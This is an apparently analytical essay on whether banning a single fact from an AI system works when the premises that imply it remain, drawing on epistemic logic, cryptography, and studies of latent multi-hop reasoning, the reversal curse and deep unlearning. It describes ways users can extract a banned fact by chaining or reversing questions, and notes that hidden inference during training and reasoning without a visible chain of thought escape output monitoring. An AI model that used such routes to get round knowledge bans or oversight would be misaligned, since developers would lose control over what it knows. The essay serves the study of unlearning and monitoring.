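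The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the whole approach. A chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate has presumably not imagined an impossible situation in which the move was safe. It is hard to say what that situation would be, though perhaps the opponent's bishop can't move or its attack is no threat. Schwarz concludes that the player has the information but fails to access it. The same objection can be raised about Camila's family. There is no plausible description of a world where the premises hold and Wyatt is not her child, and a system can miss c without representing such a world.

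### Explicit and implicit belief

Another approach, from Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), distinguishes the explicit beliefs that a system actually holds from its implicit beliefs, which are whatever would be true if the explicit ones were. Explicit belief depends on situations, which resemble worlds except that a situation can leave a statement undecided or make it both true and false. Here r is read as "h is false, or f is false, or c is true". In a situation where f is true, c is undecided, and h is both true and false, r is true because h is false. The premises h, f and r all hold in that situation, but c does not. A system that does not rule out this situation can explicitly believe h, f and r without explicitly believing c.

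This gives little protection, because the system explicitly believes that c is true unless h or f is both true and false. It already believes c implicitly, and would infer it explicitly as soon as it ruled out that Xavier both is and isn't Camila's husband.

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, had a simpler idea, which is that an agent cannot have beliefs about something it is unaware of. Their logic keeps Hintikka's possible worlds for implicit knowledge and adds a set of statements that the agent is aware of. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, write Kφ for implicit knowledge, Aφ for awareness and Xφ for explicit knowledge, and define the last by the first two:

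Xφ if and only if Kφ and Aφ

If the system is aware of h, f and r but not of c, it knows the premises explicitly and c only implicitly. A user might then ask, "Is Wyatt Camila's child?" If the question makes the system aware of c, the system explicitly knows c, because the definition requires nothing further. The system can therefore comply with a ban on explicitly knowing c and then break it just by becoming aware of c. An instruction not to think about whether Wyatt is Camila's child could have the same effect, since it also mentions c.

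The logic leaves open what awareness is. Halpern and Rêgo mention two readings: an agent is aware of a statement if it is familiar with all the basic statements that make it up, or if it can compute whether the statement is true within a given time. On the first reading, the ban fails before anyone asks a question, because the rule r, "if h and f, then c", contains c, so a system that is aware of r is also aware of c. To keep the system unaware of c, the developer would have to remove r, which is a premise. On the second reading, whether the ban holds depends on how much time the system has to compute.

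An agent can also know that it is unaware of something. In Halpern and Rêgo's example, a doctor refers a patient to a cancer specialist because she knows the specialist is aware of relevant facts that she is unaware of, although she couldn't say which. A system could similarly know that its developers had withheld some fact about Camila's family, and might look for it or ask about it.

Halpern and Pucella compared awareness and impossible worlds with two other approaches. One lists what the agent knows, and the other counts a statement as known if the agent's algorithm returns "yes" when asked about it. For any finite set of statements, all four approaches can describe an agent that knows exactly those statements, provided that the agent need not consider any genuinely possible world. If it must consider at least one, the statements it knows have to be consistent, and the approaches begin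 to differ. The set {h, f, r} is acceptable either way, but so are sets with many other kinds of gaps. These logics can represent a system that has missed c, but they give a developer no reason to expect that it will.

### Premises that never meet

Fagin and Halpern's paper also models an agent as a "society of minds", in which each mind has its own cluster of beliefs and different clusters may contradict each other. Suppose one of the system's minds holds h and r, and another holds f and r. Each mind draws every consequence of its own beliefs, but neither has enough to deduce c, so the system as a whole believes all three premises without believing c. It will believe c as soon as either mind holds both h and f.

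Elga and Rayo develop a version of this idea, known as fragmentation, in which the information a reasoner can use depends on what it is doing. They imagine two people trying to complete an English word that has four blanks followed by M and T. Both know the word "dreamt" and would spell it correctly in an essay, but only one thinks of it now. To describe the other, Elga and Rayo use an access table, which gives a separate set of probabilities for each kind of circumstance. A table for our system might look like this, with r certain in every row:

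| What the system is attending to | Probability of h | Probability of f | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camila's marriage | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wyatt's father | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Camila's children | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both records together | 0.99 | 0.99 | at least 0.98 |

Each row obeys the laws of probability, including the limit on how uncertain the conclusion of a valid argument can be. Elga and Rayo treat belief as a feature of the whole table, so the system can believe both h and f even though three rows give one of them a low probability. When a user asks about Camila's children, the system acts on the third row and doesn't name Wyatt. If the user first mentions both records, the system acts on the fourth row.

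Elga and Rayo need several rows because a single set of probabilities cannot describe a reasoner that is competent without being omniscient. In a chain of statements where each obviously entails the next, a competent reasoner gives each statement at least as much probability as the one before. It therefore gives the last statement at least as much as the first, even if nobody could see at a glance that the first entails the last. So a reasoner with one unified state of mind that gets every easy step right also gets the hard conclusions right. For such a system, a forbidden fact many easy steps away is no better protected than one a single step away.

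A reasoner can also have all the premises in one row and still miss what follows from them. For instance, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a long sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this immediately. He attends to one part at a time, and from each part he gets a little more information about how "and", "or" and "not" work in that sentence. In Elga and Rayo's model, this information spreads to every row of his table. By the end, the sentence has a probability of zero in every row, and Watson declines the bet.

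In the model, Watson remembers everything, so he keeps whatever he works out. A system that forgot each conversation would return to its old table and miss c again until someone brought the records together.

Elga and Rayo also treat the choice of what to think about next as a decision with advantages and disadvantages. A system that stood to gain from knowing who Camila's children are would have a reason to consider the family's records together. Fragmentation is therefore most reliable for facts the system has no use for, and less reliable for a fact that a developer bans because the system might plan with it.

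### What a fact is about

A reasoner may also miss a consequence because it lacks a concept. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019) defines the content of a statement as its topic together with the worlds where it is true. The paper borrows the example of William III, the seventeenth-century king of England, who might have known that his country could avoid war with France. It follows that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but William could not have known this because he had no concept of anything nuclear.

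On their account, an agent knows a statement in a frame of mind if its information there excludes every world where the statement is false, and the statement's topic is part of what the frame of mind is about. The topic of "if h and f, then c" combines the topics of h, f and c. A frame of mind that includes r is therefore already about whether Wyatt is Camila's child, and if it also includes h and f, c meets both conditions. The developer could remove the concept of being someone's child, but that would also remove r and everything else the system knew about parents and children. A user could then undo the removal by explaining the concept and restating the rule.

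Hawke and colleagues agree that topics don't explain every failure. In one of their examples, Jones knows which cities two people live in, New York for Mary and Boston for Fred, and he also knows that Boston is the more northerly of the two. He has all the concepts he needs, yet he doesn't realize that Mary will have to travel north to visit Fred. Hawke and colleagues explain this by fragmentation, as Elga and Rayo do, but add that someone who brings the premises together may still not reach the conclusion.

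In their example, a taxpayer called Mary has checked her tax return very carefully and knows that it contains no mistake. In another frame of mind, she knows that her very reliable accountant has reported one. She also knows that if the return has no mistake, the report is wrong. When she puts all this together, she sensibly begins to doubt her own checking, so she loses her knowledge that the return is correct instead of learning that the accountant is wrong.

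The same could happen to a system asked to combine Camila's records. Suppose a source it trusts has told it, falsely, that Camila has no children. When the system considers h, f and r together, it may decide that f, the record of Wyatt's father, must be wrong. It then fails to conclude c only because it has given up f, which is a contraction of its own beliefs. The developer has no control over which premise it gives up. If the system comes to distrust the source, it may accept f again and deduce c.

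Other consequences are not subject to any of these failures. Anyone who knows that Jones is horrendously late knows that he is late, because the second fact is part of the first. Hawke and colleagues criticize awareness logic for treating this as an inference that someone could fail to make. "Wyatt is Camila's eldest child" contains c in the same way. A system that knows this doesn't have to connect two records to know c, so the developer has to remove every statement that contains the forbidden fact.

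### Premises held by different systems

A developer could give the premises to different systems instead of hoping that one system keeps them apart. Suppose one system knows h and r, and a second knows f and r. Of the seven worlds that r allows, the first system leaves open the three where h is true. It doesn't know c, because in one of these worlds Xavier is not Wyatt's father and Wyatt is not Camila's child. The second system leaves open the three worlds where f is true. It doesn't know c either, because in one of them Camila is not married to Xavier and Wyatt is not her child. Only one world is in both sets, and c is true in that world.

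Logicians call c distributed knowledge in this group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distributed knowledge is what the members would know if they shared all their individual knowledge. A world remains open for the group only if no member has ruled it out. Adding a member can shrink the set of open worlds but never enlarge it, so the group keeps all the distributed knowledge it had and may gain more.

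The group also includes the people who use a system. Someone who already knows whom Camila married needs only f from the system to work out c, even if the system has never come across h. The members don't have to share everything, either. If the first system tells the second that Camila's husband is Xavier, the second knows c. That message doesn't mention Wyatt, so a developer who searched the systems' messages for the forbidden fact would not find it.

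Know-how can also be spread across a group. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two doctors are trying to cure a patient whose rare symptom has two possible causes, each needing a different medicine. Only the first doctor's hospital can run the test that tells the causes apart, and only the second doctor can interpret the result and give the right medicine. Neither doctor alone knows how to cure the patient, but the first knows how to put the second in a position to do it, by running the test and sending the result.

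### Believing without knowing

Some philosophers deny that knowledge is closed even for people who draw the inference correctly. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* describes the disputed principle as the claim that if you know P, and believe Q because P deductively implies it, then you also know Q. In Fred Dretske's best-known counterexample, a zoo visitor sees some zebras and knows that they are zebras. It follows that they are not mules painted to look like zebras, but Dretske denied that she knows this, because she has done nothing to check. Robert Nozick also rejected closure, because he held that, roughly, a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false.

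By Nozick's standard, a system could deduce c without knowing it. Suppose that if Wyatt were not Camila's child, he would be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. The system would then find the same two records, apply the same rule and still believe c, so its belief would not count as knowledge. Even without knowing c, the system would tell users that Wyatt is Camila's child and could use the fact in its plans. Dretske and Nozick question whether such a belief counts as knowledge, but the principle they reject applies only to someone who already holds the belief, and the ban was supposed to prevent the system from forming it.

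## Can a ban rely on the system failing to reason that far?

A developer who leaves h, f and r in place is betting that the system can't or won't do the reasoning needed to derive c. This is a bad bet for Camila's family, because deriving c takes only one application of a rule. It can be a good bet for facts that are harder to derive. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product can take an enormous amount of computation, and much of the encryption on the internet has relied on that difference. To judge a particular ban, the developer needs to know how much reasoning it takes to get from the premises to the forbidden fact, and how much of that reasoning the system can do.

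### Counting steps and cases

One way to measure how far the system must reason is to count steps. Let B₀ be everything the system has stored, B₁ what it holds after applying all its rules once to B₀, B₂ after applying them again to B₁, and so on. If h, f and r are stored, c appears in B₁. Suppose the system also has a record that Camila's mother is Rosa, and a rule that a person's child is a grandchild of that person's mother. Then "Wyatt is Rosa's grandchild" appears in B₂. Every fact that the rules can produce appears after some finite number of steps, so a ban that relies on the number of steps can only delay a system that keeps applying its rules.

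Steps are a crude measure, since a system with millions of records may draw millions of conclusions at each one. In *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) instead measure effort by counting case splits. In a case split, the agent supposes that some statement p is true, then that it is false, and checks whether the conclusion follows both times. A statement is in level k if the agent can confirm it with at most k splits. Level 0, which needs no splits, contains what the agent can read off its stored information after crossing out every alternative that conflicts with something it is sure of.

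By this measure, c takes no effort to infer. Under rule r, either h is false, f is false, or c is true. The system is sure of both h and f, which eliminates the first two alternatives and leaves only c. So c is in level 0, together with the records themselves.

Now suppose the system has neither h nor f. It has a midwife's note, which implies that Wyatt is Camila's child if he was born at home, and a hospital's note, which implies that he is her child if he wasn't. The system doesn't know whether he was born at home, so it can't cross out anything in either conditional, and c is not in level 0. But if it supposes that he was born at home, it can derive c from the midwife's note, and if it supposes that he wasn't, it can derive c from the hospital's note. Considering these two cases takes one split, so c is in level 1.

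Each nested split can double the number of cases. Three splits make up to eight cases and twenty make up to about a million, so a fact in a high level can be out of reach in practice. The agent may need to do even more work than this, because the definition requires only that a suitable statement to split on exists and doesn't include the work of finding it.

A fact's level also depends on what else the agent hears. Klassen and colleagues include an operator for what an agent would believe after learning something new. If a user mentions that Wyatt was born at home, c drops from level 1 to level 0. A user who can't supply the missing fact can still help with what is often the hard part by suggesting which cases to consider.

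Klassen and colleagues let the agent decide how much effort a question deserves, since that depends on the situation. A developer who relies on inference taking too much effort would want the agent to put very little effort into one particular question and as much as necessary into all the others. That requires some part of the system to recognize the question, which is a different kind of protection from inference being difficult.

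### What the system's own procedure can compute

Halpern and Pucella's algorithmic knowledge, one of the four ways mentioned earlier to describe a reasoner with gaps, replaces numbered levels with the system's actual procedure. The procedure can return "Yes", "No" or "?". A statement counts as known if the procedure returns "Yes", while "?" makes no claim about the statement. Halpern and Pucella call a procedure sound if it returns "Yes" only for statements that are true in every world the system leaves open, and "No" only for statements that are false in at least one of them.

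If the system's information rules out every world where c is false, a sound procedure can't return "No" for c. A ban that leaves the premises in place therefore relies on the procedure returning "?".

Computer security researchers sometimes prove that it is safe to rely on the limits of what an adversary can infer. The standard adversary, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, can split a message into its parts and decrypt a message if it has the key, but it can't break the encryption without it. Suppose it intercepts one message that contains h in encrypted form and another that contains the key next to a greeting. It can split the second message, take out the key, and decrypt the first message to obtain h. If nobody ever sends the key unencrypted, a designer can prove that no sequence of these operations produces h.

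Such a proof covers only the operations on the list. A real eavesdropper could also guess a short key by trying every possibility, which the model leaves out. The designer must therefore argue separately that guessing and code-breaking take too long, and for some widely used codes that argument depends on the difficulty of factoring.

### Factoring

A person can factor 8,633 by hand by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The 24th prime, 89, divides it exactly and gives 97. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. If the two primes have 125 digits each, a computer can still check the answer quickly, but finding it by trying one prime after another would take more than 10¹²⁰ divisions. Mathematicians have much better methods, and in 2020 a team used one to factor a 250-digit number known as RSA-250. The work took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor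 core. The keys that protect ordinary web traffic are often more than 600 digits long.

The statement "89 is a factor of 8,633" follows from arithmetic alone. A contraction that removed it would have to give up one of the axioms of arithmetic, which would make the system useless for most purposes. If the forbidden fact is the factors of the number that protects Camila's messages, the developer can't rely on withholding the number, because this kind of encryption requires publishing it. Her messages are protected only by the difficulty of computing the factors, a form of protection that banks and governments have accepted for decades.

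Cryptography can rely on attackers failing to factor a large number, but for reasons that rarely apply to other facts. The person who makes a key chooses its length, and can add digits until the best known attack would take longer than anyone could wait. Nobody can lengthen the inference from a marriage record and a paternity record to the name of a child. Cryptographers have also spent decades attacking the problem in public, so they can estimate how hard a key of a given length is to break. But these estimates cover only known methods. A large enough quantum computer could factor quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, and a faster method for ordinary computers would have the same effect.

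Factoring also shows that the amount of computation depends on the question. A procedure can check whether 89 is a factor of 8,633 with one division, and this kind of check stays fast for numbers of any practical length. By Halpern and Pucella's definition, the system then knows every true statement of the form "p is a factor of N", although it can't find the factors of N when asked for them. That inability is enough to keep the factors of a 600-digit number secret, because nobody will guess the right p. It would give little protection in the case of Camila's child, because if there are a hundred candidates, a user can name them one at a time and see which one the system confirms.

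### Combining two stored facts

Nobody can list the rules that a language model uses. Halpern and Pucella discuss a similar case, in which Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message but doesn't know what algorithm Eve is using. They suggest that Alice assign a probability to Eve's success without modeling the algorithm. A developer can likewise test a language model to estimate the probability that it will infer a banned fact.

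Most of the tests use questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Answering takes two hops, from Russ to his spouse and from the spouse to the city. If the model can write out its reasoning first (chain of thought), it can write the spouse's name and then look up the city as if asked about that person directly. If it must answer at once, both hops have to happen inside the network. The network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, so it has to find the spouse in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up the city.

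Two studies from 2024 are out of date as measurements of what models can do, but they show where the difficulty lies. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) examined the internal representations of three Llama 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first hop, from song to singer, they swapped in a different song and checked whether the original wording made the network represent "Stevie Wonder" more strongly. It did in about 70 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. To test the second hop, from singer to mother, they strengthened that representation and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did in about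 60 percent of cases. Both happened in about 40 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance.

Results varied a lot around the average. For up to 23 percent of the kinds of question, such as "mother of a song's singer", the evidence of both hops appeared in more than 80 percent of prompts. Larger models were clearly better at the first hop but no better at the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes later research that found a similar pattern, in which a model often retrieves the right intermediate person or thing but its later layers don't use it.

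A correct answer to a question about Stevie Wonder may just mean that the model read the answer somewhere. To rule this out, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the individual facts, with each fact worded in thirty different ways and the two facts of a pair never in the same document. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn how such questions work. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

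The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, and they answered most of the two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they couldn't, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues suspected that the network might have stored the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, so the computation had already passed that layer when the second fact was needed. They forced one model to store the facts in the right order, but its score stayed at chance. They now suspect that training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the network to produce the name Hay as an output, in a form it can't use to look up another fact. Writing the name down solves this because the model then reads it as input.

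The barrier was much weaker under other conditions. When both facts of a chain appeared in one training document, or in the prompt, an 8-billion-parameter model could sometimes combine them without writing out the steps. It also did better when one of the facts was real. After learning that Scala was the favorite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, it could sometimes say who created her favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the new fact more than 99 percent of the time and the real one about 65 percent of the time. It answered about 20 percent of the questions that required combining the two, roughly a third of what its knowledge of the separate facts would have allowed.

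For Camila's family, this suggests that a biography mentioning both her marriage and Wyatt's father is riskier than the same two facts on unrelated pages, even if it leaves out whose child he is. It also suggests that experiments with invented facts may make a ban look safer than it is, since most facts developers would want to ban are connected to things the model learned from ordinary text.

Newer results depend heavily on the model. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters and on up to 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The two-hop test was about as simple as possible. The model was given three people's birth years and told that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. It then had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing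 among the three years would be right a third of the time. The best of the 8-billion-parameter models reached about 50 percent, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt. Allen-Zhu notes that larger models may well learn the skill.

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that models can combine two or three facts without writing out their reasoning. The test questions joined real facts that are unlikely to appear together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately, and always giving the most common answer would have scored under 5 percent.

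| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn off its reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer returned with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected and inflated its score.

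The scores for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they let the network do more computation before it answers because it has more tokens to process. Without them, Gemini's scores fall to 46 and 18 percent, and Claude Opus 4's fall to 17 and 5 percent. Repeating the question several times helps about as much. So the accuracy lost with each hop also depends on how the user formats the prompt.

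All these figures are for models that were not allowed to write out intermediate steps. Many current systems write out their reasoning by default, and even in 2024 doing so was enough for models to combine two facts they had learned separately. A developer who relies on the difficulty of the second hop must therefore prevent the system from writing intermediate steps and prevent users from asking for the steps one by one.

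### Facts that run in one direction

Both records in Camila's family end with Xavier: Camila's husband is Xavier, and Wyatt's father is Xavier. To answer "Who is Camila's child?", a model has to go from Camila to Xavier and then from Xavier to Wyatt, which means using the second record backwards. This can make a difference for a language model, though it doesn't for a person.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on a fact in one order often can't recall it in the other. They trained models on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each set had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings. When the question followed the training order, giving the description and asking for the name, the largest version of GPT-3 was right 96.7 percent of the time. When the question gave the name and asked for the description,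 it was right 0.1 percent of the time. For facts the model had learned with the name first, giving it the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more wordings and examples of other facts in both orders didn't help.

The effect also appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity 79 percent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it could name the celebrity 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, so Berglund and colleagues repeated the test on Llama models without such training and found the same gap.

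A ban can't depend on this for long. A model can easily reverse a fact that appears in its prompt, so a user can ask for the fact in the direction the model can recall, then paste the answer back into the prompt. A question that names both people may not need a reversal. To answer "Is Wyatt Camila's child?", the model can go from Camila to Xavier and from Wyatt to Xavier, then match the two results. Checking a named child this way is easier than finding the child's name, just as checking a factor of a number is easier than finding one.

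The reversal curse also depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in blanks in the middle of a text. On one test of reversal, GLM scored about 80 percent and Llama scored 0, and a different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. These models were far better at reversal than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. A company might adopt such a method just to make its model more useful, without considering which bans relied on the old weakness.

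### Facts that no document states

So far the missing conclusion has followed from two or three records, but it can also follow from thousands, none of which reveals it alone. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model would draw such a conclusion during training. They chose five real cities, including Paris, and replaced their names with codes such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving its approximate distance or direction from a known place. The known places were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that no nearby place would reveal the city's identity.

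When then asked which city the code stood for, the models gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average. They could also use the fact to pick out a typical food of the hidden city, giving the correct choice a probability of 57 percent when the other options came from neighboring countries. The prompts in these tests contained no distances, and the models wrote no reasoning.

In other experiments, models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could write down its definition, at least for simple functions such as x + 14. Models that had seen only individual coin flips could tell to some extent whether a coin came up heads 70 or 80 percent of the time, a distinction that takes at least 122 flips to make with 90 percent confidence. This is not strictly deduction, since flips are evidence of a coin's bias but never guarantee it. For the developer, the result is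 the same, because the model has still worked out a fact it was never told.

Treutlein and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training records in a prompt, again without letting it reason in writing. It did worse than the fine-tuned models and essentially failed on the cities. They infer that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than reconstructing them from memorized records when questioned. If so, the inference happens before the system is released, and a developer who monitors what it writes afterward will not observe it.

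This evidence is also very hard to remove. Exact distances from three known cities are usually enough to locate a place on the globe, so almost any three distance records for a city form a kernel. To break every kernel, a developer would have to delete all but two of the distances. The records in the experiment contained small errors, so a few would not have been enough to identify Paris reliably, but thousands are far more than enough.

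Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 would piece together anything dangerous outside such experiments. Even in the experiments, the models' success varied a lot and depended on the wording of the question, and they struggled with complicated functions. Each had also trained on a data set of almost nothing but relevant clues, while the clues to a dangerous fact in ordinary text would be mixed with an enormous amount of other material. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four of the tasks they gave to both.

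### How long the margin lasts

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. As a test, he asked whether any model could answer two questions before 2026. The first was the sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death (92 + 76). The second was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. When Greenblatt tested newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the first correctly in all 128 attempts. With extra numbers in the prompt, Gemini answered the second correctly about 80 percent of the time, while Claude never did. Greenblatt concluded that Gao had been wrong. A ban that relied on Gao's prediction would have failed within three years.

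The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues (November 2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that this ability closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Developers who rely on a system's weak reasoning therefore often work for the same companies that are trying to improve it.

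In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether people could work out a secret design from public information. The United States government kept the design of nuclear weapons secret, but much of the physics behind it was in university libraries. The laboratory wanted to know how much protection the secrecy gave against the next, or "Nth", country that might want such a weapon. Young physicists with new doctorates and no experience of weapons work had to produce a design from unclassified sources. Three people took part in all, and by 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's own experts judged credible.

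The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had slightly more to work with than public sources. When they proposed an experiment, laboratory staff calculated what its result would have been, which no library could have told them. They also knew from the start that a solution existed, so they did not risk spending years on something impossible. And they produced only a design on paper, which is far from a weapon. Still, the experiment showed that the missing inference took only three person-years of work. That is even less of an obstacle to an organization that can run many copies of a capable AI system at once, at least for the parts of the work that can proceed in parallel.

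Mathematics is a purer case because its premises are public and complete, and only effort separates anyone from the conclusion. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns recipes that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The conjecture was that if such a recipe, roughly speaking, stretches or shrinks every small region by the same factor, another set of polynomials can always undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false for lists of three or more numbers. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

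The conjecture's falsity always followed from ordinary algebra, but for 87 years mathematicians who knew every premise failed to deduce it. Anyone judging by their record would have thought the conclusion safely out of reach. Now that a counterexample is known, a reader can confirm it by multiplying out some polynomials and checking that two different inputs give the same output. A system that could never have found the counterexample can do the same check once a user types it in.

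## What happens when a single fact is unlearned from a language model?

A developer who can't count on the model to reason poorly has to remove the premises that imply the forbidden fact as well as the fact itself. The usual unlearning methods don't look for premises, and the developer normally lists only the forbidden fact for removal, so the effect on the premises depends on how the network stores them. Training a model to forget that Wyatt is Camila's child may leave its knowledge of the rest of the family intact, or it may damage dozens of other relationships that the model stores in a similar way. Researchers have measured how often each outcome occurs, and what else the model loses when the premises are removed on purpose.

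### One fact in a family of a hundred people

Wu and colleagues, who devised the example of Camila's family, were the first to define deep unlearning formally. A method deeply unlearns a fact if the fact no longer follows, by a given set of rules, from the facts that remain in the model. This is the Success condition from the theory of contraction, applied to a language model. Researchers don't all use the terms in the same way. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also applies the term "superficial unlearning" to cases where a method accidentally erases irrelevant knowledge.

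Wu and colleagues used invented facts because the databases of real facts they looked at had too many gaps. Some recorded that country A borders country B without recording that B borders A. It is also hard to find a question that reliably shows whether a model knows a given fact. Their fictitious family of 100 people has 400 relationships and 300 biographical facts (everyone's birth year, birthplace and job), along with 48 rules for deducing relationships from one another. They trained four models on all 700 facts, the largest being Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They then picked five facts for each of 11 kinds of relationship and tried to unlearn these 55 facts one at a time.

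The experiments covered four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, adjusting the weights to make the target fact less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers the target's probability, but it limits how far the model drifts from the original, so it is less likely to damage the model. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it has thoroughly memorized the target, then shifts the original's weights in the opposite direction. Who's Harry Potter uses the same kind of copy but only lowers the probability of the words that became more likely in the copy.

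Each result has two scores, recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of the facts in a minimal removal that the method removed. If there are several minimal removals, recall is measured against the one the method came closest to completing. Accuracy is the share of the other facts that the model still knows. When the records also name Camila as Wyatt's mother, and the only rules are the two used earlier, the minimal removals are {c, m, h} and {c, m, f}. Suppose a method removes c and m, and also makes the model forget a banker's birth year. It has removed two of the three facts in either set, so recall is 2/3. Whichever set is used, the model has lost one of the 697 other facts, so accuracy is above 0.99. But c still follows from h and f, which the model still knows.

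Any recall below 1 means that someone can still deduce the target. If the target no longer follows from what the model knows, the lost facts include at least one complete minimal removal, so recall is 1. (Measured recall can be slightly too low, because Wu and colleagues check only a sample of the minimal removals.) They required only 0.8 for both recall and accuracy, but no method achieved this on any model. Gradient ascent on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 came closest. When it ran long enough to bring recall to at least 0.8, accuracy averaged 0.77, which means that in the attempt to remove one fact, the model lost roughly 160 others. When accuracy was kept at 0.8 or above, recall averaged 0.75.

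Removing only the target fact was much easier, and gradient ascent did it with little loss of accuracy. Also removing the premises that imply the target is hard because a single target in this family can require removing more than ten facts. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did better than those with about 1.5 billion, often by around 0.1 on either measure. Wu and colleagues suspect that larger models better capture how facts are related, so training against one fact also affects the facts that imply it.

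The unintended damage fell mostly on other family relationships. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two larger models, they kept more than 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family relationships. Some of the lost relationships may have been irrelevant to deducing the target and merely resembled it. A question about someone's uncle looks much like a question about someone's child, even when one answer has no bearing on the other.

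These results depend on the 48 rules, some of which are only usually true. One rule says that the brother of a woman's child is also her child, which can be false for half-brothers. Two others, at least as printed in the paper, count the spouse of a person's child as that person's child. Full recall can therefore require removing premises that don't establish the target.

The rules also leave out some evidence. In the generated family, people have their father's surname and usually share a parent's birthplace. Suppose the only deduction of c uses h and f, and a method removes c and f. The model still retains the fact that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt's surname is also Ross. A user could make a good guess at c from this, but the removal is a complete success as measured by recall, because no rule mentions surnames. The biographical facts, which survive best, provide more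 such clues.

### Support that falls short of proof

The evidence for a real fact often suggests it without proving it. A model that has forgotten who runs a company may still know that a certain person attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* to explain why they replaced fixed rules with a judge that weighs the evidence.

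Researchers tested unlearning on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), using facts from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts built largely from Wikipedia. For each model, they chose 200 target facts that it affirmed with high confidence. After unlearning, they looked for related facts that the model still retained. Starting from the target's subject, they asked the model about possible links to people, places and things nearby in the database. They kept each link that the model affirmed with enough confidence and repeated the process from the other end of that link, going up to three links out. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated, from 0 to 5, how surely one could infer the target from the collected links alone.

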